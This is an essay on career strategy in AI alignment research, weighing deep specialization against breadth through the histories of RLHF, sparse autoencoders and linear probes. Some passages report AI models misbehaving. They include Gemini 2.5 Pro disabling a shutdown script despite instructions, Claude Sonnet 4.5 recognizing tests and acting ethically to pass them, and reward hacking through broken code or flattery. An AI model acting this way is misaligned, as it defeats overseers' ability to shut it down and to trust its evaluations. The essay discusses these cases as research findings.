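# Breadth or deep specialization in an AI alignment research career

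## The choice a new alignment researcher faces

AI alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users want, and on finding out when they don't. Its methods change every few years, so a new researcher has to decide how much time to put into one method and how much to spread over several. A graduate with a mathematics degree, decent Python and funding for two years could spend all of that time on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking the internal activity of a language model into parts, and get to know them about as well as anyone. Or she could divide the time between methods for training models, testing them and examining their internals, and become competent in all three areas without being outstanding in any.

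Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a comment on his guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), a recent bachelor's graduate asked whether choosing a research agenda should take hours, days or weeks, given that everything learned afterwards depends on it. (A research agenda is a sustained programme that ties a problem to a set of methods and a reason to expect progress.) Nanda replied that a weekend on a small project would teach more about personal fit than a lot of reading, and that many newcomers look for the optimal thing to do and forget to do anything. This is sound advice for choosing a weekend project, but it doesn't settle how to spend the two years.

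### What the work consists of

80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* describes a misaligned system as one that aims to do things people don't want. It places most research between experiments on current models and mathematical work on the properties future models should have. The graduate's options are all at the experimental end, where there are more jobs.

After its first training, on vast amounts of text, a language model can only continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. It completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way developers train such a model to answer as people would like.

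RLHF takes three steps. Developers first train the language model to answer questions and follow instructions. Then they collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, and use these to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score r. In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so a lead of two points means a chance of about 88%. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to write the kind that score well. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so the language model can learn to write answers that score well but that nobody wants. In early 2023, RLHF drew most of the interest in post-training, the set of techniques that developers apply after a model's first training.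 Lambert now calls it "just one piece of post-training".

Evaluation means building tests of whether a model is capable of something dangerous, and of whether it would do it in practice.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to analyze them. To detect deception, a researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, then fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used such probes in *Caught in the Act* to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones, with more than 90% accuracy at best, in open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On the smallest models, the probes did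 no better than chance.

A single probe also doesn't work well for every kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured performance by AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. A single general-purpose probe raised AUC by 0.032. Matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108, though they did the matching with hindsight.

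A researcher has to know what she is looking for to build a probe. If she doesn't, she can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of work from 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, explains the design. The first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of "features", and the second approximately reconstructs the activations from that list. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and total feature activity, so only a very small fraction of the features are above zero for any given word. Researchers hope that each of these has a meaning a person can name.

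Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that researchers use the same name for several different claims about a feature. A feature may predict that a text is positive, or make the model write more positively when a researcher turns it up, even if the model doesn't use it to judge sentiment. Simpler methods also sometimes work better than SAEs. In one comparison they discuss of ways to control which language a model answers in, a direction computed straight from the activations scored 84.5, and one built from SAE features scored 42.3. The two worked on different layers, so the SAE itself may not explain the gap. Even a researcher who wants to work only on SAEs therefore needs to know the simpler methods well enough to tell whether her SAE is adding anything.

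### Narrow in what?

A specialist focuses their work and learning on one narrow area or method. A generalist covers several in less depth. A T-shaped researcher has deep skill in one area (the stem of the T) and working knowledge of many others (the bar), enough to follow the papers, run the standard experiments and notice when someone else's method would work better.

"Generalist" has another meaning in AI safety hiring, where it usually refers to people who run programmes, manage staff, or handle operations and communications rather than do research. An organization that can't find enough generalists in this sense is short of managers and organizers, so its shortage isn't a reason for a graduate to learn three research methods instead of one.

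These definitions don't specify what counts as an area, and a researcher can specialize in at least four kinds of thing. One is a tool, such as PyTorch, the code library many researchers use to build neural networks. Another is a method, such as SAEs. A third is a problem, such as detecting deception, which the researcher tackles with whatever works. A fourth is a discipline, such as statistics or reinforcement learning, which is much older than language models and has uses far outside alignment.

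The graduate's profile looks different at each level. Suppose she is weighing two years on SAEs against two years on detecting deception:

| Level | Two years on SAEs | Two years on detecting deception |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Narrow: PyTorch and an SAE library or two | Broad: whatever each method requires |
| Method | Narrow: SAEs, with simpler methods for comparison | Broad: probes, SAEs, monitors that read a model's output |
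| Problem | Broad: deception, multilingual text, search, reasoning | Narrow: deception |
| Discipline | Linear algebra and optimization | Statistics of classification and experimental design |

Both plans look like specialization, but one applies a single method to many problems, while the other uses many methods on a single problem. A researcher who picks deception as their problem can't be too attached to any one method. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for catching deception and sabotage, notes that most earlier work relied on monitors that see only what a model writes, and that direct comparisons between these monitors and probes have had mixed results.

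A case from Google DeepMind shows what working from the problem is like. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by the company's interpretability team, describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems but would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team wanted to know whether this was real misalignment. Methods that read activations take a lot of resources on a model of that size, so the researchers first read the model's written reasoning. It suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time, and they investigated no further.

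These people are generalists in method, but they still specialize in one discipline. The DeepMind team also advises interpretability researchers to first choose problems where knowledge of a model's internals is likely to give them an edge, and then to try every method, starting with those that need the fewest resources.

A good deal of the argument about breadth comes from confusing these levels. A researcher can go deep in one field without being tied to one method. Nanda's guide advises newcomers against working on small refinements of the SAE, which he considered a fad near its end, but this isn't a warning against specializing. The guide also lists using SAEs among the techniques a newcomer must learn, and it aims to train interpretability researchers, who are specialists. Conversely, somebody who has learned five SAE libraries may feel well-rounded and still have only one method.

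### What it means for a skill to hold its value

The graduate wants her two years to be worth something later, which could mean three things. She may care about research impact, meaning how much her work adds to what other people know or can do. She may care about employability, meaning whether somebody will pay her to use the skill. Or she may care about mobility, meaning how soon she could do useful work on the next important problem, whatever it turns out to be.

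A skill can stay useful while the expected impact of further work with it falls. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then gave them lower priority. The researchers still thought the technique useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it. They judged it much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length before answering, because fewer people had studied them. In their view, one more SAE paper could be expected to have less impact than before, partly because so many others were writing them.

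Someone who writes such papers can still be employable. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test that DeepMind's safety team once gave for research engineers, which was to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A good engineer who learned by working on SAEs would pass it. The test dates from a time when AI wrote much less of the code, so it may count for less now. RLHF skills are more clearly saleable, since Lambert describes a large industry that sells RLHF and related training as a service. That holds however much or little another RLHF paper would add to safety.

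Mobility is harder to see until a new problem arrives. One arose in 2025, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that correlated with recognizing a test. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. They had partly fixed an evaluation problem using general skill with activations and one of their simplest techniques; SAEs did no better. This is one case, and the DeepMind team favours this way of working, but it suggests that the level at which a person specializes affects how widely the skill applies.

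### Three answers, and where they part

Advocates of deep specialization think a new researcher should master one method, because original results and a reputation tend to go to people who know something better than others do. Advocates of broad generalism recommend learning several, because any single method may fall out of use before it justifies the time spent learning it, and because someone who knows several can pick the one that fits the problem. A third option, known as T-shaped, is to become very good at one method and have a working knowledge of the rest.

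Nanda's own career seems to support specializing early. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that anyone who joins a fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people extremely quickly. He also attributed his success mostly to luck, and said he entered mechanistic interpretability at the right time, when there was excitement but hardly any people. Someone who specialized just as deeply in a method that was about to fade would have had a different experience, and would be less likely to be interviewed about it.

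All three positions in this debate accept that researchers should know something outside their own method. They disagree about facts that hardly anyone has measured for alignment researchers in particular, and most of the figures come from scientists, inventors and engineers in general. Years on one method build judgment if researchers find out soon and reliably whether their work succeeded, but may build only confidence if they don't. The choice also depends on whether people who specialize early stay ahead of those who try several things first, whether specialists or generalists gain more when a field speeds up, and how quickly technical skills lose their value. It depends too on how hard it is to change area, because a wrong choice is less serious if it is easy to leave.

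If an AI assistant can bring a newcomer up to a working standard in an unfamiliar method within days, the graduate has less reason to spend two years acquiring breadth. The same assistants may also take over much of the detailed work that specialists now do. And if AI systems will be doing most alignment research in a few years, the graduate has to consider whether each plan would produce useful results before then.

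## How alignment methods have risen and faded

Suppose the graduate had won her two years of funding in October 2023 and spent them on SAEs. Anthropic published one of the first convincing SAE results that month, but seventeen months later one of the field's leading teams announced that it was giving the method lower priority. If she had instead learned RLHF when it appeared in 2017, she would have waited five years to see it in a mass-market product, and she could still be using a version of it today.

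In *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), a survey of who was working on what, Gavin Leech wrote that in his five years around the field "the live agendas have changed completely". That is roughly true, but methods have changed less than agendas, and the skills people use to apply those methods have changed even less.

### RLHF, replaced part by part

RLHF grew out of work on games and simulated robots. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A reward model trained on about 900 of these answers, which took one person less than an hour to give, was enough to teach the robot a backflip that would have been hard to specify by hand.

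OpenAI spent the next few years adapting the method to language models and presented InstructGPT in early 2022. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, the successor to InstructGPT, followed in November 2022.

Researchers began replacing parts of the method almost immediately, starting with some of the human feedback. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* used a language model to judge which of two answers was less harmful, based on a written list of principles. People still judged helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure stayed much the same.

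The next was the separate reward model. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rests on a piece of algebra. RLHF normally penalizes the language model for drifting away from its starting point, with a strength β. The ideal model under that penalty takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If p is the new model's probability for an answer and p₀ the starting model's, this gives:

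r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))]

The rescaling factor cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. The chance that a person prefers A depends only on this difference in reward, so it now depends only on the language model's own probabilities. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the human comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In his survey, Gavin Leech singled out DPO as apparently the year's big advance in this line of work.

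Then reinforcement learning came back with a different source of reward. A program can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on a piece of code, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. Lambert and colleagues named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in late 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model how much the method could improve reasoning. But in the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek went back to reward models built on preferences for everyday requests, where a program can't check, for example, whether advice to a grieving friend is tactful.

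RLHF has lost the central place in research that it had in early 2023, but it has become routine in practice. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on improving models by optimizing their output, the family of methods that includes RLHF, with funding from most of the industry. It also lists new variants of both RLHF and DPO among that year's research. In late 2026, human preferences are best seen as one source of reward among several, used mainly where answers can't be checked automatically.

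### The rise of SAEs and the tests of 2025

SAEs rose much faster. In the autumn of 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and a team at Anthropic independently showed that people could often understand the features SAEs found in language models. Anthropic found more than 4,000 features in a tiny model with one layer and 512 neurons. By May 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. In a forum thread on *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed* since September 2023, Neel Nanda called SAEs "a really big deal" in mechanistic interpretability.

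Sparse autoencoders were hard to evaluate because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare their features with. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that researchers had mostly relied on substitutes such as reconstruction error. A team could spend a year reducing that error without learning whether it understood models any better.

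Researchers were also finding flaws, such as feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words that start with S might stay at zero on one S-word that has its own feature.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had themselves invested heavily in SAEs. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), they reasoned that if the method was to be useful for ambitious purposes, it should already make possible something that was hard without it. They tested it on detecting requests with harmful intent, including ones disguised by a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to comply. They thought a probe that used only a few SAE features should pick up the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and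 should therefore cope better with unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can draw on everything in the activations.

The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks added. Others were reworded to be innocent, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in the harmful text. The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent rewordings that were not in the training data.

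The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

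The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. With the original Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAEs were losing useful information.

SAEs did help in one way. While looking through the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions. The researchers cleaned up differences of this kind before the final comparison, which made it slightly unfair to SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from data that SAEs had helped to clean.

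Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test, published at the machine learning conference ICML, with 113 datasets for tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognizing basketball players. They imagined a researcher who tries five standard methods on validation data and uses the best one on the test data. They then checked whether she would do better with SAE probes as an added option. With plenty of balanced data, she would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average result would get slightly worse.

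The researchers also tested SAE probes on poor data, where SAEs might be expected to help more. Having SAE probes available brought no meaningful improvement on average when they cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one answer far more common than the other. They then compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe. The SAE probe did no better when they flipped up to half the training labels. Across eight datasets, it often did worse when tested on altered data, such as text in another language.

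Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both tests, so the two are less independent than they look. But Smith and colleagues also based their decision on disappointing results from other groups, which had used SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge or to steer what the models write. They argued that no single failure would have settled the matter, but that a real breakthrough shouldn't have been this hard to find a use for.

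### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test didn't measure what SAEs are for. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalize better to unfamiliar prompts. He thought the experiment instead tested whether a classifier generalizes better when it relies on only a few sensible concepts. He thought that might have been true and was glad somebody had checked, but he thought interpretability researchers had been bad at choosing tasks where their methods could realistically help.

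Marks preferred tasks where researchers lack the data to train an ordinary probe. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from gender. They used SAE features to remove that reliance without any examples labelled by gender, which a linear probe for gender would have needed. But simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well, and Marks accepted that this made him less confident the SAE approach would work on harder cases.

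Marks seems to be right about the narrow point. Smith and colleagues themselves wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent may also not be a single concept inside the model, in which case no SAE could find a feature for it. But none of this restores the hope that made SAEs so popular, that they would give a nearly complete list of what a model is thinking. Marks had never counted on that himself, but he agreed that people who had counted on it had "a big update to make".

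After the tests, the DeepMind team still valued SAEs for the narrower job of open-ended exploration, which is probably the best description of their use in 2026. Arb Research lists work that applies an SAE-style tool to the preference data used in RLHF, using interpretable features to describe what the data reward. Researchers have also developed related methods. A transcoder imitates the calculation that part of a network performs, so that researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. A crosscoder finds features shared between layers or between two models, which helps show what a round of training has changed.

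Other researchers skip the list of features and try to turn activations directly into text. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists two such tools, SelfIE and LatentQA. LatentQA trains a language model to answer written questions about another model's activations, so a researcher could ask what information about the user the activations contain. This is much easier to use than a list of a million features, but a fluent answer may be wrong, and there is still no list of true concepts to compare it with.

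### What three annual surveys show

The *Shallow review* surveys, published in late 2023, 2024 and 2025, estimate how many full-time staff work on each alignment agenda. They are the closest thing the field has to a census, but they are rough. The compilers weren't specialists in most of the topics, used public information, and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. Their estimates for some of the agendas that changed most are below.

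| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and related training | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | more than 500 |
| SAEs and related methods | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Changing activations to steer a model | about 15 and about 20, in two entries | 10+ | 20–100 |
| AI control: getting safe work from a model that may be hostile | about 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong: using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | no separate entry | 10–50 | 2–20 |
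| Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | listed, no estimate | no public output from the 2023 project | 10–100 |
| Systems with formal safety guarantees | about 5 and about 1, in two entries | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Emergent misalignment: narrow bad training that makes a model misbehave broadly | none | none | 10–50 |

The table's figures for people working on RLHF, "more than 500" and "1,000+", can both be true of the same workforce, so they don't show that half of those people left in 2025. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had also renamed the entry from "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment", to give the agenda a name that the people working on it would accept.

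The apparent drop in steering in 2024 has a similar explanation. The 2023 survey had one entry for changing activations to understand a model and another for changing them to control it, and listed the same research under both. A commenter suggested merging them, and the next edition had a single entry. The two entries on formal guarantees were also merged. The evaluations entry, by contrast, was split. The 2024 survey had one broad entry for capability and safety tests, while the 2025 survey's *Evals* page has separate entries for general capabilities, autonomy, weapons of mass destruction and self-awareness, among others.

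In 2025, Arb Research estimated that 30–60 people worked on pragmatic interpretability, which uses simple tools on concrete safety problems. It gave the same estimate and the same ten names for a catch-all entry called "other interpretability", so it may well have counted one group of people twice. Although the agenda looks new, several of those people had been doing interpretability for years.

Research on models' written reasoning has been renamed, but it has also grown. In 2023, Anthropic had a project to make models think out loud so that people could check their reasoning. A year later, the project was on a list of agendas without public output. In 2025, much the same idea appears as "chain of thought monitoring", with 17 outputs and backing from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In between, developers had begun to sell models that reason at length before they answer, which gave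 researchers much more reasoning to read. Someone who gave up on the topic in 2024 because it looked dead would have left just before this growth.

Other changes went beyond relabeling. Emergent misalignment became an agenda because researchers discovered a surprising effect in 2025 and others rushed to explain it. In 2023 AI control was essentially the project of one organization, Redwood Research, but by 2025 the survey also listed the UK's AI Security Institute and three of the largest AI companies. There were losses too. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had about 30 people in 2023 and a promise of a fifth of the company's computing power, was gone a year later. The 2024 survey's "graveyard" listed only the name as dead, and when a reader asked whether the team had dissolved too, one of the compilers answered that the agenda was alive elsewhere.

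Most surprisingly, the table's estimate for SAEs rose in the year of the bad results. Some of the rise comes from people finishing projects they had already started, and some from counting relatives such as transcoders in the same entry. Some of the work is also criticism, including the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, which is one of the 44 outputs that Arb Research lists under this heading. Still, plenty of researchers can keep working on a method after a leading team loses confidence in it, at least for a while.

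As far as these surveys show, relabelling explains most of the change in the RLHF, steering and evaluation entries, but little of the change in the control and emergent misalignment entries. The surveys can't support a yearly rate of turnover, because the ranges are too wide and what each entry covers keeps changing.

### What outlasted the methods

Linear probes are slightly older than RLHF and also predate chat assistants and SAEs. Researchers were using them to examine neural networks by 2016. During the SAE boom, they were mostly used as a simple baseline for SAEs. After the tests of 2025, Smith and colleagues saw them as a way to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour that needed little compute, and the deception probes of 2026 belong to the same line of work.

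Linear probes are an old method but can still be unreliable, so a graduate who learns to use them also has to learn when to distrust them. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one researcher recalled finding in 2023 that probes classified well, but mostly by relying on accidental patterns, and that the directions they found were useless for steering a model. Subtracting the average activations of one group of examples from those of another worked better for steering.

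She would learn that mostly from experimental design, which affected the outcome of the 2025 tests more than knowledge of SAEs did. The researchers had to set aside unfamiliar data, choose between methods without looking at the test results, give the simple methods a fair chance, and notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The same skills apply to testing a tool that turns activations into text. Before trusting one, a researcher would want to know whether she could learn more from it than from reading what the model wrote or asking the model directly.

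Knowledge of reinforcement learning has had a less steady history. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) took its training algorithms from existing work on games and robots, and OpenAI later applied the same kind of algorithm to language models. When DPO arrived in 2023, it looked as though people who worked on preferences might no longer need to know reinforcement learning. Less than two years later, reinforcement learning on checkable answers was central to the most capable models. The reward now came from a test program instead of a human judgment, but developers still had to decide how far to let the model drift and watch for ways it could score well without doing the task. For example, a model can learn to pass a set of tests with code that doesn't work, just as it can learn to flatter a human rater.

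A skill can therefore lose value for a while without becoming obsolete, and much of what someone learns from working on a fading method is useful beyond it. An SAE specialist knows how to choose a sparsity penalty and how to rescue features that never activate, which is useful mainly while people continue to train SAEs. She also knows how to collect activations from a large model, change them, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. The DeepMind team carried that second kind of knowledge into its later work comparing models before and after training and studying models that reason at length.

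## The case for deep specialization

An SAE specialist can use much of what she knows in other work, so specializing is less risky than the possible failure of any one method suggests. That answers an objection to specializing, but the positive reasons for it come mostly from studies of inventors, chess players and professors, and some of them apply much better than others to a field as young as alignment.

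### The climb to the frontier

Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what others have found, which takes years in a mature field. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) that newcomers have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer, or learn a smaller part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest. One of his examples is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

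Jones found signs of both responses in US patent records. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change technological field between patents. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, though this figure covers only inventors whose birth dates Jones could find on a public website, and they weren't a random sample.

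Jones also compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventors in deeper fields worked in bigger teams and changed field less often but, more surprisingly, started hardly any later. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technological categories, and it was nearly the same for furniture as for organic compounds.

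To explain this, Jones built a model in which people choose a field as well as how much of it to learn. They move towards the fields that pay best for the effort, until crowding has made all of them about equally attractive. After that, nobody has a reason to study longer for one field than for another, so the depth of a field affects only how much of it each person covers. If D is the amount of knowledge in a field and b is the share that one person learns, then for two fields:

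b₁ / b₂ = D₂ / D₁

Somebody who enters a field twice as deep will master half as large a share of it.

The same equation predicts breadth in a shallow field. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo writes that people from physics and mathematics often don't realize how much shallower deep learning is. He thinks they can start research if they can code and know first-year undergraduate maths, and pick up the rest as they go. The literature has grown since then, with well over a hundred studies on SAEs alone. Still, if Ngo is even roughly right, the graduate could reach the frontier of two or three alignment methods in her two years. The burden of knowledge is a better argument for specializing in an underlying discipline such as statistics, which is old and deep enough that nobody learns all of it.

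### What experts see and what they miss

A specialist's knowledge also changes what she notices. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. With pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered more of the real positions because he recognized familiar groups of pieces, not because he had a better memory in general.

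Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser found something similar in physics in 1981. They asked eight doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to put problems about springs in one group and problems about inclined planes in another. The doctoral students grouped problems by the principle that solves them, so a spring problem and an inclined plane problem could go together if both called for conservation of energy.

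An alignment researcher with this kind of knowledge might look at two deception detectors, one a probe and the other a monitor that reads text, and see at once that both got their high scores from the same flaw in the test data. That ability would be very useful, and a researcher is unlikely to learn it from a weekend with each method. But alignment researchers often don't find out whether they were right, whereas chess players and physics students do, usually soon. The chess master's advantage also depended on patterns from real games, which the random boards lacked. Similarly, an SAE specialist's eye for features may be of little help with a tool that produces no features.

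Familiarity can also hide a better solution. For *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. People could solve it by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several more problems with the same method, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3, with a target of 20. The method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most of those who had practised the method used it again, while nearly everyone who hadn't practised it found the shorter solution. Many of the practised group then got stuck on jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25, where the method fails but 28 − 3 works.

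A specialist can fairly reply that a few minutes of drill isn't expertise. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested expert chess players in *Inflexibility of Experts: Reality or Myth?* (2008), using positions that had a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. The well-known sequence kept many strong players from finding the shorter one, and lowered their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. However, the effect shrank as skill rose. The players most at risk knew the standard solution but weren't yet skilled enough to find a better one, and a researcher two years into her first method may be in the same position.

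In a companion study, Bilalić and his colleagues tracked players' eye movements. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but kept looking at the squares that mattered for the first. So a specialist's resolve to keep an open mind probably isn't enough. A fixed rule, such as always running a linear probe before an SAE, is safer because it doesn't rely on her noticing anything. Specialists can follow such rules, as the DeepMind team did when it tested its own SAEs against linear probes.

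### What specialists publish

Specialists seem to write more papers. In *Not by Productivity Alone* (2007), the sociologist Erin Leahey studied samples of tenure-track academics in sociology and linguistics. Her measure, as described in *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), relates the number of different keywords in a person's publications to the number of publications, so someone who keeps returning to the same few topics counts as specialized. Academics who specialized less published less, those who published less were less visible to their colleagues, and those who were less visible earned less. In *Gendered academic careers* (2008), Leahey, Crockett and Hunter followed careers over time and again found that the main benefit of specializing was more publications. Only women seemed to become more visible by specializing.

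*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), which covers 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, also found that specialists published substantially more papers per year throughout their careers. But at every stage, generalists' papers were more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive, measured by whether later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. Specialists may publish more partly because the second paper on a topic is quicker to write than the first. If so, an SAE specialist could start publishing much faster while each new SAE paper was becoming less useful.

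Working in several fields doesn't always reduce a scientist's output. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, followed almost 900 scientists at university research centres. Those who wrote separate papers in different disciplines published more than others. Those who often combined distant disciplines within a paper published slightly less than those who rarely did (24 articles against 26), though they collected more citations (297 against 253). The slowdown seems to come from combining distant ideas and collaborating with people who think differently.

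The best evidence for specializing concerns citations per paper. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, 2022) compares each of 29,197 biomedical researchers with themselves across three-year periods of their career, so lasting differences in talent can't explain the result. When researchers were one standard deviation more specialized (roughly the step from average to more specialized than five in six peers), their papers got about 25% more citations. Early in a career, the gain was as much as 75%, perhaps partly because unknown researchers can get noticed more easily in a small community.

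All of these researchers had published at least 100 papers, so the sample leaves out anyone who specialized early in a topic that went nowhere and then quit. The results were similar for researchers with 75 to 99 papers, but those people had succeeded too. Specialization here meant sticking to a small set of topics, so a researcher who always worked where Alzheimer's disease, electrophysiology and drug discovery meet would count as very specialized. An alignment researcher who spent years detecting deception with probes, SAEs and text monitors might count as well, so the finding isn't a reason to specialize in one method rather than one problem. The same researchers also got more citations after larger changes of topic between periods. This suggests specializing deeply for a few years and then changing topics, although research on the "pivot penalty" finds that work far from a person's earlier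 work tends to have less impact.

Other fields give a less favourable picture:

- In *Diversification versus specialization in scientific research* (2019), 61.4% of professors had their most-cited article in their core field. That sounds impressive, but people who write mostly in one field will tend to write their best paper there. The advantage in median impact was small. In mathematics, for example, specialized work had the higher median for only 51.5% of professors.
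- *Facets of specialization and its relation to career success* covers more than 80,000 sociology dissertations in the US. A narrowly focused thesis made no substantial difference to whether its author later became an advisor. Publishing on a consistent theme afterwards helped a lot, though less for people who were already very productive.
- Dellas, García and colleagues (2025), in *Research output diversification and performance*, found the opposite of the biomedical result among 7,691 economists. Those who covered more topics in their first five years had more publications and citations after fifteen, even allowing for how many papers they had written early on, and were less likely to stop publishing. Able beginners may simply find it easier to write good papers on many topics, and the early-career figures don't fully rule this out.

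Biomedicine depends on expensive laboratories and large teams, while an economist can often work with one co-author and a dataset. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that the rewards may differ in fields like economics. Alignment research includes both cheap work, such as training a probe on a small open model, and expensive work, such as running an experiment on a frontier model, so neither result applies directly.

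### Entering a small field early

Another argument for specializing is that it can bring seniority quickly, especially in a young field. Suppose a field doubles in size every year and nobody leaves. After three years, seven in eight of its members have less experience than someone who was there at the start. In a field of constant size where newcomers replace one person in twenty each year, reaching the same position would take about 40 years. The early specialist in a young field gets to supervise others and set the agenda long before most researchers would. A study of mathematicians after the Soviet collapse suggests that this person may also benefit as the field speeds up.

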